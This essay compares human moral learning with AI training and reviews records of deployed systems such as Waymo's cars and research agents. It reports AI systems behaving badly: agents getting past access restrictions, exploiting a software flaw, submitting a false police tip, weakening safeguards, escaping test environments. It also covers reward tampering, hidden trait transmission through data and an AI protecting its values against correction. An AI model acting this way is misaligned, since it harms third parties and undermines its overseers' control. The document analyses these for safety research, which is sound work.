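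None of these experiments gave people and models the same lesson followed by the same test. For a fair comparison, researchers could hire people to give subtly bad advice on one subject, tell half of them that the advice was for a training course, and then measure their honesty in an unrelated task. They could fine-tune models on the same advice and give them the same task. Even then, the people would already have loyalties, reputations and a reason for taking the job, and could refuse to let the job change how they treated anyone else.

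### What trainers can take from moral education

Moral education has been a good source of ideas for training models. Claude's conduct improved when it was trained on reasons, advice and admirable characters, and in the experiments that compared them, reasons and advice helped more than repeated examples of the right action. The comparison with teaching also suggests asking what each example implies about the assistant giving the answer. If a company needs a model that writes insecure code for security classes, the training examples should include the request that makes the code legitimate.

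The similarity between human and machine learning is a poor guide to how far a lesson will spread. An employer who asks a programmer to cut corners may make the programmer careless, but has little reason to expect that the programmer will want to enslave humanity. A developer who fine-tunes a model on careless code can't assume that the damage will be limited to code. Nor can a developer assume that a model has good character because it resists one kind of temptation. Training can produce that resistance and little else, since the model may have learned a shortcut that fits the examples.

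Models can learn bad conduct in ways that have no human counterpart. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A developer who read all of this data would have seen only numbers, and so could not have judged what it taught as a parent can judge a schoolbook.

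Developers therefore have to inspect the data before fine-tuning and test the model's conduct afterwards, even if the task is narrow and looks harmless. The tests should cover unrelated subjects and use both ordinary conversation and the format of the training data, because misconduct can appear in one and not the other. Developers also need some tests that are very different from the training data, because after they train a model on dilemmas like those in a test, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

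## What human development suggests about AI values

Nobody can yet test an AI system far more capable than people, so many researchers guess what such a system would value by analogy with people, the most capable learners they can study. They disagree about whether the better guide is how evolution shaped the human species or how each person grows up.

### Evolution and contraception

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is an animal's success at passing on copies of its genes, whether through its own offspring or its relatives'. Selection has acted on our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years, yet people use contraception. Few men volunteer as sperm donors, although donating is one of the easiest ways to have many descendants.

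Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argued in 2022 that AI developers should expect something similar. Even if they train a system on an exact and simple goal, it may not pursue that goal in circumstances unlike its training.

Suppose one prehistoric person wants sex and another wants descendants. Without contraception, both might leave five children, so selection would favour neither desire. If contraception becomes available, the first may have no children while the second still has five. The network that recognised cows by the grass behind them failed in the same way when it was shown cows without grass.

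Human evolution shows that strong selection for one outcome can produce intelligent beings who want something else, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Developers can also look ahead, unlike natural selection, and if they foresee a change in circumstances, they can include it in the training.

How badly evolution failed depends on which goal we have in mind. People didn't evolve the goal of spreading their genes, but they did evolve lasting desires for food, company and good standing. Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), suggested that human emotions might be an example of successful alignment, because they evolved in a very different world and still guide what people do. An ancient part of the brain makes people want success, and a newer part works out what counts as success today. Sutskever agreed that people, even those with serious mental conditions, care very reliably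 about how others see them. He thought hunger was a less reliable guide, since it misleads people when food is plentiful.

### Learning within a lifetime

Alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner replied in 2022 that a single human lifetime is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is. Evolution changes genes, which help set up the brain's rewards and ways of learning. These then produce a person's values from experience. Anyone who knew the person's rewards, learning methods and experience could ignore evolution when predicting their values. AI training resembles learning within a lifetime because developers choose the rewards and the data, and gradient descent changes the network directly.

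Pope gave further reasons to prefer human lives over human evolution as evidence. There are billions of lives, they vary, and researchers can observe them and sometimes experiment, whereas the human species evolved only once and left poor records. He also argued that evolution could not have instilled the goal of genetic fitness. Selection can act only on differences, and nobody in prehistory had the concept of genetic fitness, so people could not differ in how much they valued it. In judging how training goals relate to learned values, Pope at the time gave about 60 per cent of the weight to human learning and about 4 per cent to evolution. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

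On this view, people's values overlap a good deal with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving a dog probably doesn't want a future without dogs. But people also act on values they formed earlier, even when doing so brings them less reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them a lifetime of intense pleasure but killed a member of their family.

This is a milder warning for developers than the lesson from contraception. It suggests that training rewards will recognisably shape what a system values, but that the system may stop seeking those rewards when its circumstances change.

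The billions of human lives are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because people share nearly all their genes and have much the same inborn rewards. Their lives show how values vary with experience in one kind of brain, but they are little evidence about a learner with different rewards. Pope's point about the missing concept of genetic fitness is also limited, because people now understand the concept and still don't adopt fitness as their goal. Language models are exposed to human values throughout pretraining, which gives developers an advantage that evolution lacked, but a model could understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal.

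### What genes can specify

Turner argued that genes can't install most human values directly. To make people fear death, for example, genes would have to build a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death. But people learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one brain to another. Developers have the same difficulty with an untrained network, since they can't tell which of its parameters will represent trees. Genes can attach rewards to signals with predictable wiring, such as sweetness on the tongue. Shard theory, Pope and Turner's account of human values, holds that people develop their other values by learning from simple rewards of this kind.

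Sutskever described the same puzzle to Patel. He found it easy to see how evolution could make people like a smell, because a smell is a chemical and the nose has sensors for it. People have no sensor for social standing, so a large part of the brain has to work it out from many clues. He had wondered whether evolution made people care about whatever activity occurred at a fixed location in the brain. He rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain to surgery still develop the usual regions, all in the remaining half.

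Byrnes has proposed a solution, which an essay in Asterisk explains. He divides the brain into a learning part, mainly the cortex, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part is largely fixed from birth and has crude senses of its own, including one that detects faces and sudden movement. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors lie between the two parts, and each learns to predict a particular signal from the steering part, such as the signal to laugh or to run away.

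Laughter is his best-developed example. When someone tickles a baby, inborn circuits detect slight danger in a situation that is otherwise safe, and the baby laughs. The Thought Assessor for laughter receives connections from many neurons in the cortex, and it strengthens the connections from neurons that were active just before the laugh. Those neurons might at first represent a parent's wiggling fingers and years later a pun or an awkward silence, so the genes don't need to specify what a pun is. Shame at making a mistake in front of an admired colleague could develop in the same way.

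Some of the evidence fits Byrnes's proposal. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if most of the brain's detailed evolved design were there. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy, and this correction stops when the bird sings to a mate. A brain can therefore base reward on an internal comparison with something it has learned. This evidence doesn't show that human friendship or shame works as Byrnes proposes, and he acknowledges that the biological details are missing.

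If Byrnes is right, Turner's obstacle is real but humans evolved a way around it. Byrnes thinks this may involve hundreds or thousands of separate steering signals, so copying the human method would take much more than a few simple rewards.

### The heritability of values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory leaves too little to the genes. His evidence comes mostly from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, a simple estimate of heritability is

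heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose identical twins' scores on a scale of religious belief correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. Heritability is then 0.4, meaning genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation between people. The other 0.2 of the identical twins' correlation comes from growing up in the same home.

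In 2015, Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 twin studies covering nearly 18,000 traits and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. For 69 per cent of the traits, shared genes alone could explain why twins were alike. Miller reports that political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable, and that genetic influence often grows with age. For intelligence, heritability rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards at birth and everything else came from experience.

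Miller also rejects the argument about unreachable concepts. He points out that genes can build a spine without access to a finished one, because selection keeps the variants that work. That explains spines, which grow in the same place in everyone, but not how genes could locate a concept whose location depends on what each person has learned.

Heritability also measures how much genetic differences account for differences between people, not how a trait develops. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents, so the heritability is low. Conversely, support for a political party can be heritable even though no gene can contain the idea of a party. Genes that make novelty slightly more pleasant, or threats slightly more alarming, could influence party support through ordinary learning. Their influence could grow with age as people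 gain more freedom to choose their surroundings. The twin studies therefore don't refute shard theory's central claim, but they are evidence against any version in which everyone starts with the same few rewards.

Inborn differences between children also weaken the hopeful analogy between training an AI and raising a child. Children who grow up in the same home, with the same parents and rules, often turn out quite different. If small inborn differences matter so much within one species, an AI system with very different rewards could learn very different values from the same lessons.

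### Where kindness comes from

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, estimates that more than 95 per cent of people have inborn social drives, which make them care about other people's welfare and approval as ends in themselves. He thinks kindness depends on these drives and doesn't follow from intelligence or from experience of cooperation.

Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. An observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds people joining it. These facts are a reason to join only if the observer already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do as others do, and a stronger one if they admire Ahmed. Someone without social drives would learn the same facts and feel no such pull. He also cites a book in which empathy lessons taught psychopaths to fake empathy better. On this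 account, a good upbringing works because most children already care what other people feel and think.

Sutskever is more hopeful that concern for others could arise without special rewards. He suggested to Patel that people feel empathy because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, since that is most efficient. A sentient AI might therefore find it easier to care about all sentient beings than about humans alone. Patel replied that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so caring about all of them might not protect people.

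Byrnes's view has better support on this point. Hunters and soldiers model the minds of those they mean to kill, so understanding what someone feels is not enough to make a person care about it. Sutskever's argument also assumes that AI systems will be sentient, which nobody has established.

### A plan to learn from experience

Byrnes's essay criticises a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that future agents will learn mainly from the results of their actions and rely much less on human text. A user might tell such an agent "improve my fitness". A neural network would turn this into a reward by combining measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combines the measurements.

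Byrnes objects that a capable agent could raise the measurements without improving anyone's fitness. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to make them sleep, and force the user to report satisfaction. The table gives invented figures for that plan and for honest coaching.

| Measurement | Honest coaching | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Steps recorded per day | 9,000 | 40,000 |
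| Hours of sleep recorded | 7.5 | 9 |
| Satisfaction reported, out of 10 | 8 | 10 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of the three, tampering earns more reward than honesty whatever the positive weights are, because it scores higher on every row. The user's feedback can only change the weights, so it can't make honesty the better plan. Byrnes compares the set of possible rewards to a hundred-dimensional snake pit, in which choosing carefully where to stand doesn't help.

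The argument requires an agent that can control every measurement, including the user's feedback. A weaker agent would tamper with the step counter, the user would complain, and the developers would correct the reward. Byrnes accepts that such repairs work now and will keep working for some time. He expects them to fail when an agent can foresee them and plan to avoid them, for instance by hiding what it is doing. Silver has said in an interview that human distress signals could steer an agent away from harmful plans, but that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes has shown that the published plan is incomplete, but he has not ruled out that some reward of this general kind could work.

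Even a perfect reward might not determine what an agent wants. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect they would come to crave it, and some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's pleasure. Both groups act on their present values to prevent a future reward from changing those values. This is admirable in a person, but developers would find it hard to correct an AI that protected its values in the same way.

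Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, since human brains produce compassion. But no one knows how the brain's social rewards work, so developers can't yet copy them.

### Whether imitation preserves kindness

Byrnes makes an exception for today's language models. When a model learns in pretraining that a person would probably write a kind reply at some point in a text, it becomes more likely to write one itself, even if it has no desire to imitate anyone. People imitate more selectively. If someone they despise takes up skateboarding, they become less likely to try it. Because language models get so much of their behavior from human writing, Byrnes accepts their apparent kindness as some evidence of real kindness.

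Byrnes doesn't expect it to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. People invented language, science and industry with nobody to imitate, so he concludes that an AI able to do the same must rely on search. Such a search uses whatever works. An agent that has learned that lying is bad may in practice avoid only the lies that would be found out. Byrnes therefore expects ruthlessness unless designers discover how to prevent it, whether or not superintelligence comes from language models.

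One reader of the essay objected that a model which starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it gets better at planning. The reader argued that the people who invented science chose actions for their results, and most of them were not ruthless. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models that spend thousands of years in a sealed box, building new sciences. He thinks the models would have to choose which new ideas to keep by whether the ideas work, and that the influence of human writing would then fade over the centuries.

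That is possible but not inevitable. Human societies also keep the ideas that work, and many have kept some regard for the weak. Byrnes's explanation is that each new generation is born with social drives, which a model would lack. So the main question is whether values learned from text can survive long training for results, as inborn drives survive in people.

Developers can study shorter versions of this now, because the models that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics in 2026 had a good deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that such training had led to a small but growing amount of callous behaviour. In a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who researches fine-tuning, guessed that models' more sophisticated actions mostly come from human-like personas, with no alien agent hidden underneath. But he also thought that reward hacking, in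 which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, may show a drive for reward that the persona hasn't fully absorbed.

### Whether better generalisation would bring better values

Sutskever thinks the most basic fault of AI models is that they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours. The comparison is less apt now that models do so well at unfamiliar games, but it may still hold for lasting skills and judgement.

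Sutskever thinks people have a very robust sense of whether things are going well, with addiction as the main exception, and that emotions are part of this sense. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple.

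Sutskever then applied this to alignment, telling Patel that an AI's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to act on them. He asked whether both might be cases of unreliable generalisation, and what would happen if AI generalised much better. He said these questions can't be answered yet, so this is a conjecture. *Value generalisation theory of change* gives a reason to take it seriously. Nobody can define human suffering exactly for every future, but people understand an instruction to prevent it and have some idea how to apply it in new situations. An AI that could do this equally well would need far fewer rules.

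Another alignment researcher has replied that better generalisation would mostly make AI more capable. Nearly any training rewards capability, even training that goes wrong. If developers meant to train a model on weather records but accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn something useful. But good values improve a model's score only when the people giving the rewards recognise them.

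Suppose raters compare pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, and prefer the honest answer 950 times and a flattering one 50 times. A model that always gives the honest answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 on each of the 950 and 4.6 on each of the 50, or about 240 in total. A model that has learned what raters like, and always gives their choice a probability of 0.99, has a total loss of about 10. Training favours the second model. If it generalises well, it will be good at pleasing people in situations the raters never saw.

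The same researcher argues that learners tend to correct mistakes in their abilities but not in their values. A model might wrongly learn that the answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. If this makes its bridge design fail in a simulated storm, it can trace the fault and drop the habit. If it has learned to make users emotionally dependent on it, no such failure will reveal the mistake, and whether it tries to change depends on what it already values. Similarly, a student whose heart races before an exam tries to calm down because the feeling gets in the way of something the student wants, but hardly anyone tries to correct their liking for sex that doesn't produce children.

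This is a strong argument against expecting a more capable learner to develop good values automatically. It is weaker against Sutskever's idea, because people can work out what their teachers mean even when the lessons are flawed. A child whose parents teach honesty, but smile when the child praises an ugly present, can still learn to be honest and make an exception for presents, rather than learning to do whatever earns a smile. A learner with that kind of prior would treat most of the raters' 50 flattering choices as errors or special cases. The argument about values also leaves room for some self-correction, since a model that mostly cared about its users could object to its own manipulative habits. It is unknown how good its values would have to be at the start.

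If models generalised better, developers would also need fewer training examples and could check each one more carefully. With 1,000 hours of expert time, they could spend 36 seconds on each of 100,000 examples, or an hour on each of 1,000. The longer checks would reduce errors in the rewards, though not those the experts fail to notice.

The fine-tuning experiments on Claude support parts of both positions. Good conduct generalised widely from training on ethical advice but hardly at all from training on test-like dilemmas. Values can therefore generalise well, but what the training rewards matters a great deal. Even if models learned from fewer examples, developers could still reward the wrong thing.

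### Minds with more power than their teachers

An AI that learned values exactly as a child does could still be dangerous. Byrnes estimates that up to one person in twenty lacks the usual social drives, and many people who have them still do serious harm. A society can cope with this because most people are about equally powerful and can restrain the rest. An AI company gives copies of one model to millions of users, so a fault in that model's values would be in every copy.

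People have treated those who can't restrain them both well and badly. Byrnes notes that Europeans in the Americas could have gained from peaceful trade, but often gained more by killing or enslaving the people who lived there. He also points out that working adults look after pets and retired parents, who produce nothing for them. Pope expects that a dog lover who gained enormous power would not wipe out dogs. That seems likely, but no one has ever grown up able to outthink everyone else and make copies of themselves.

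The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has found hope in the relationship between a baby and its mother, one case where the weaker side has great influence over the stronger. The essay in Asterisk suggests that neuroscientists could turn this idea into a research programme by looking for the inborn signals behind maternal care. It warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent system.

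An AI's values may not need to be human-like to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's motives to the way image models classify pictures. Adversarial images can fool these models, but the models may still be reliable enough for their purpose. If a mix of strange drives produces the fairly good conduct of today's AIs, he thinks similar drives might also keep more powerful systems safe. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models fairly well aligned. It considers it a close call whether to trust the values of the older model Claude 3 Opus, as they would develop on reflection, or those of an average person.

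An AI system needs to be more reliable when its failures would do more harm. If it misreads a photograph, the damage is usually limited, and the developers can add the photograph to the next round of training. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith says the central difficulty is that developers have no safe and direct way to test an advanced AI's motives. To find out for certain whether a system would seize power if it could, they would have to give it a real opportunity to do so.

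Developers could train an AI on imagined opportunities. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests including decisions about whether to escape human control, or how to run the world if the chance arose. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a system intelligent enough to notice. Parents seldom face this problem, because a child's power grows slowly and other people can still take it away. Sutskever told Patel that he now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually, and that a limit on the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to impose one.

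## What deployed systems show

Companies already use AI on a large scale to drive taxis and to do research and office work on computers. The record includes situations few testers would think to set up, such as police deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway. But nobody gives the same work to a comparable group of people, so the record is better evidence of what the systems did than of whether people would have done better.

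### Waymo's crash record

Driving comes closest to allowing a comparison with humans, because public agencies have counted human drivers' crashes for decades. Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. They had 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a reduction of 95 per cent.

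These figures imply that average drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and that Waymo had about 185, a gap far too large to be due to chance. In the more serious category, average drivers would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo had about three. Three more Waymo crashes would have lowered the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance.

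Average drivers are not a matched group either. They include drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars, so a sober adult in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Analysts have pointed out another limit, that Waymo's cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. In one of those cities, Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Austin still accounts for only 21 million of the miles in Waymo's own count, so a problem there might not show in the overall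 average.

A low crash rate matters most to pedestrians, but it is a poor measure of learning because Waymo's cars can see in every direction, never drive tired or drunk, and have had vastly more practice than any person. How the cars respond to correction is easier to judge from a mistake that someone pointed out to the company.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and lights flashing, and to wait until it moves. Austin's school district has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who don't. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025.

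Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. In December it filed a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. But Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By then there had been 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

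"The Waymos were not learning," Assistant Chief Pickford of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026). Pickford contrasted them with people who had been ticketed, about 98 per cent of whom did not get a second ticket in the same semester.

The 98 per cent figure is weak evidence that people learn from tickets. Suppose 6,000 violations fell at random on 150,000 drivers over a semester, and no one learned anything. Each driver would have a 4 per cent chance of a violation. A driver who got a ticket would on average have half the semester left, and so about a 2 per cent chance of another, which means 98 per cent would still not get a second ticket. People may well become more careful after a ticket, but the police would need to compare how often the same drivers passed stopped buses before and after to show it.

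The count for Waymo has a similar gap. Its cars committed 19 violations in roughly the first twelve weeks of school, about 1.5 a week. In the eight weeks after the update, they committed five more. About three of those weeks were holidays, so the rate was about one per school week. The update may have helped, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance. The rates also depend on how many stopped buses the cars met. The later violations show that the update and the recall did not remove the fault.

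Pickford was right in a more literal sense. The district mails each ticket to the car's registered owner, Waymo LLC, and the car's parameters stay fixed until the company sends new software. For the cars to improve, Waymo's staff had to find the fault, collect examples, change the system, test it and release it. They were still collecting data on the district's buses in December, four months after the first violations.

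Human drivers did not learn as a group either. The district issued more than 7,000 tickets that school year, nearly all of them to human drivers, because at most the driver who gets a ticket learns from it. A fix that worked would have ended all of Waymo's violations at once.

The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. Stopping then would have protected the children without requiring the cars to learn anything.

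### Closed lanes on the freeway

A second correction failed in 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May because its cars had trouble detecting construction zones. In June the company reported more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed freeway work zones. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, worked on the software and later resumed service.

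On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

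Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated". The ban can be justified even if the crash record is accurate, because road crews depend on drivers staying out of closed lanes, and a car that enters one without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. According to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, its human benchmarks are also for surface streets, so a good result there is little evidence about freeways.

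People drive into work zones too, and without a rate per mile for both, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do it more often. But the repeated failures suggest a problem with generalisation. Closures differ in their cones, signs, lighting and parked trucks, so the cars can still fail at a new one after engineers fix the dozen cases they know about.

### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars run the same software, so they are in some ways one driver in thousands of places. This changes the risk even if the average number of mistakes stays the same.

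Suppose a city introduces a new kind of road sign, and each of 1,000 human drivers independently has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it. About ten will misread it, and almost certainly no more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 self-driving cars all run the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes it misread the sign. If the model has the fault, all 1,000 cars will misread the sign; otherwise, none will. The average number of misreadings is ten in both cases, but if each misreading caused a crash, emergency services could handle ten crashes more easily than a thousand.

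Real fleets are less uniform than this, since cars can have different hardware and a shared fault does harm only in situations that trigger it. Still, if three cars enter the same closure on the same day, their mistakes probably share a cause.

Sharing also has advantages. An examiner who finds a weakness in one human driver learns only about that person, whereas a tester who finds one in a Waymo car has probably found it in thousands, and a single update can correct them all. But an update can also give every car a new fault, so it is safer to release it to a few cars first and watch them.

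Penalties also apply to the whole fleet. A person who drove into a closed lane would at most lose their own licence, while California's order kept every driverless Waymo off the state's freeways, including cars that had never entered a work zone. That was reasonable, because a clean record is little reassurance if the car runs the same software as the three that failed.

### Agents that did not stop

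A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as browsing websites or writing and running programs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude, acting as such an agent, worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude got past a token or a fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies.

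Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that in July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip through the site's form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam, and the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

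Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal. It gives examples rather than rates, so we can't calculate how often Claude gets around a restriction, or whether it does so more often than office workers, who also borrow passwords and ignore warnings. But the cases show that Claude's training did not reliably make it stop at restrictions, even when its own developer was using it.

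To a conscientious employee, a restriction such as a locked filing cabinet is usually both an obstacle and a sign that someone wants them kept out. In these cases Claude acted as if a restriction were only an obstacle. Reinforcement learning may encourage this, because a model rewarded for finishing tasks benefits from getting past whatever is in the way, unless the scoring also penalises unacceptable methods.

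Anthropic regards earlier incidents, from its cybersecurity exercises, as much more serious. In September it reported replaying one of them with clearer signs that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still took offensive actions. Newer models repeated the harmful behaviour less often, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. Anthropic also noted that the models pursued only the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and did not hide what they had done.

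### How often research agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents used by the company's own researchers succeeded without human help 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25 per cent when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. The figures cover August to mid-October.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says the agents failed at 75 per cent of the coding tasks. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75 per cent includes tasks that an agent finished after one correction from a researcher. Few new employees would finish three quarters of their assignments without asking a question.

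OpenAI calls this pattern a jagged frontier, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to show that, because code that serves a model to millions of users is hard for people too. To find out whether the agents' mix of strengths and weaknesses is unusual, OpenAI would have to give engineers the same assignments under the same rule against outside help.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Comparisons over time have a different weakness because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed the work they gave the agents. Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of unusual ones. If routine tasks go from half of the total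 to three quarters, overall success rises from 40 to 50 per cent even though the agents are no better. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide real progress. Increases this large probably include a good deal of real improvement, but the figures don't show how much is due to changes in the work.

For a manager, the difference between tasks matters more than the average. An agent with a 79 per cent success rate can be a useful extra check on a training run that people also watch. If it is the only check, the result depends on whether its failures are false alarms or missed problems.

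### Controls designed for people

Employers and governments control people's work with licences, probation, instructions, reprimands and liability. These depend on assumptions about how people learn, some of which don't hold for AI.

A driving licence relies on skills carrying over to situations not in the test, such as roadworks. Waymo's cars have a good record on city streets but still drove into closed freeway lanes. California's order suits this kind of learner because it bars the cars from freeways but not from city streets. Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards.

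Licensing a driver also assumes that the person will drive much the same way next month. This assumption holds better for a model with fixed parameters than for a person, but only until the company changes the software. A licence for an AI system should therefore apply to one version and to the conditions in which that version has proved reliable.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the company's agents as having reached the level of a "research intern", who can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Human interns learn the job by doing it, and probation assumes that beginners will improve in this way. An agent's parameters don't change as it works, so it won't improve from one assignment to the next unless OpenAI trains it on the results or gives it notes from earlier work.

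Probation can still serve as a test, and a fleet can complete it quickly. A fault that appears on average once in 300,000 miles would take 30 years to show up in a person who drives 10,000 miles a year, but one day in a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. The test has to start again with every new version.

An employer who gives instructions relies on the worker to fill in what they leave out. A temporary worker asked to test some web forms would not need a warning against sending the police a false tip about a murder. Language models have read enough text to learn that they shouldn't do this either, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably have agreed if asked, but that knowledge did not prevent it from sending a false tip.

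Developers can put the same instruction into every task an agent receives, so they don't have to rely on its memory as they would with a person's. But a technical barrier is safer where a breach could do serious harm. After its October investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The barriers themselves also need protection. Two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes also reports.

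A reprimand works if the person remembers it, understands which act it was for and wants to avoid another. A deployed model can remember a reprimand only through saved notes. Its developers can train the next version on the mistake, but that version may learn too narrow a lesson, as Claude did when Anthropic trained it on dilemmas that closely resembled its tests. A manager can often accept an employee's assurance that a mistake won't happen again. For an AI system, the equivalent is a test on cases that differ from the original mistake. Waymo's claim in December that it had fixed the school-bus problem needed support from such tests.

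Liability relies on people to foresee a penalty and change their behaviour to avoid it. An AI system has no money or licence to lose, but the managers of the company running it do, so liability carries over to AI better than the other controls. The penalty has to be large enough for those managers to notice. Two dozen traffic tickets cost a company like Waymo almost nothing, whereas losing its freeway service in five areas is expensive. California has also sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards.

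Liability also fails if nobody notices the harm. The school buses in Austin carried cameras, but the false tip in Philadelphia went undetected for about two months. To hold companies liable for what their agents do online, governments will probably have to make the companies record those actions, search the records for harm and report what they find.
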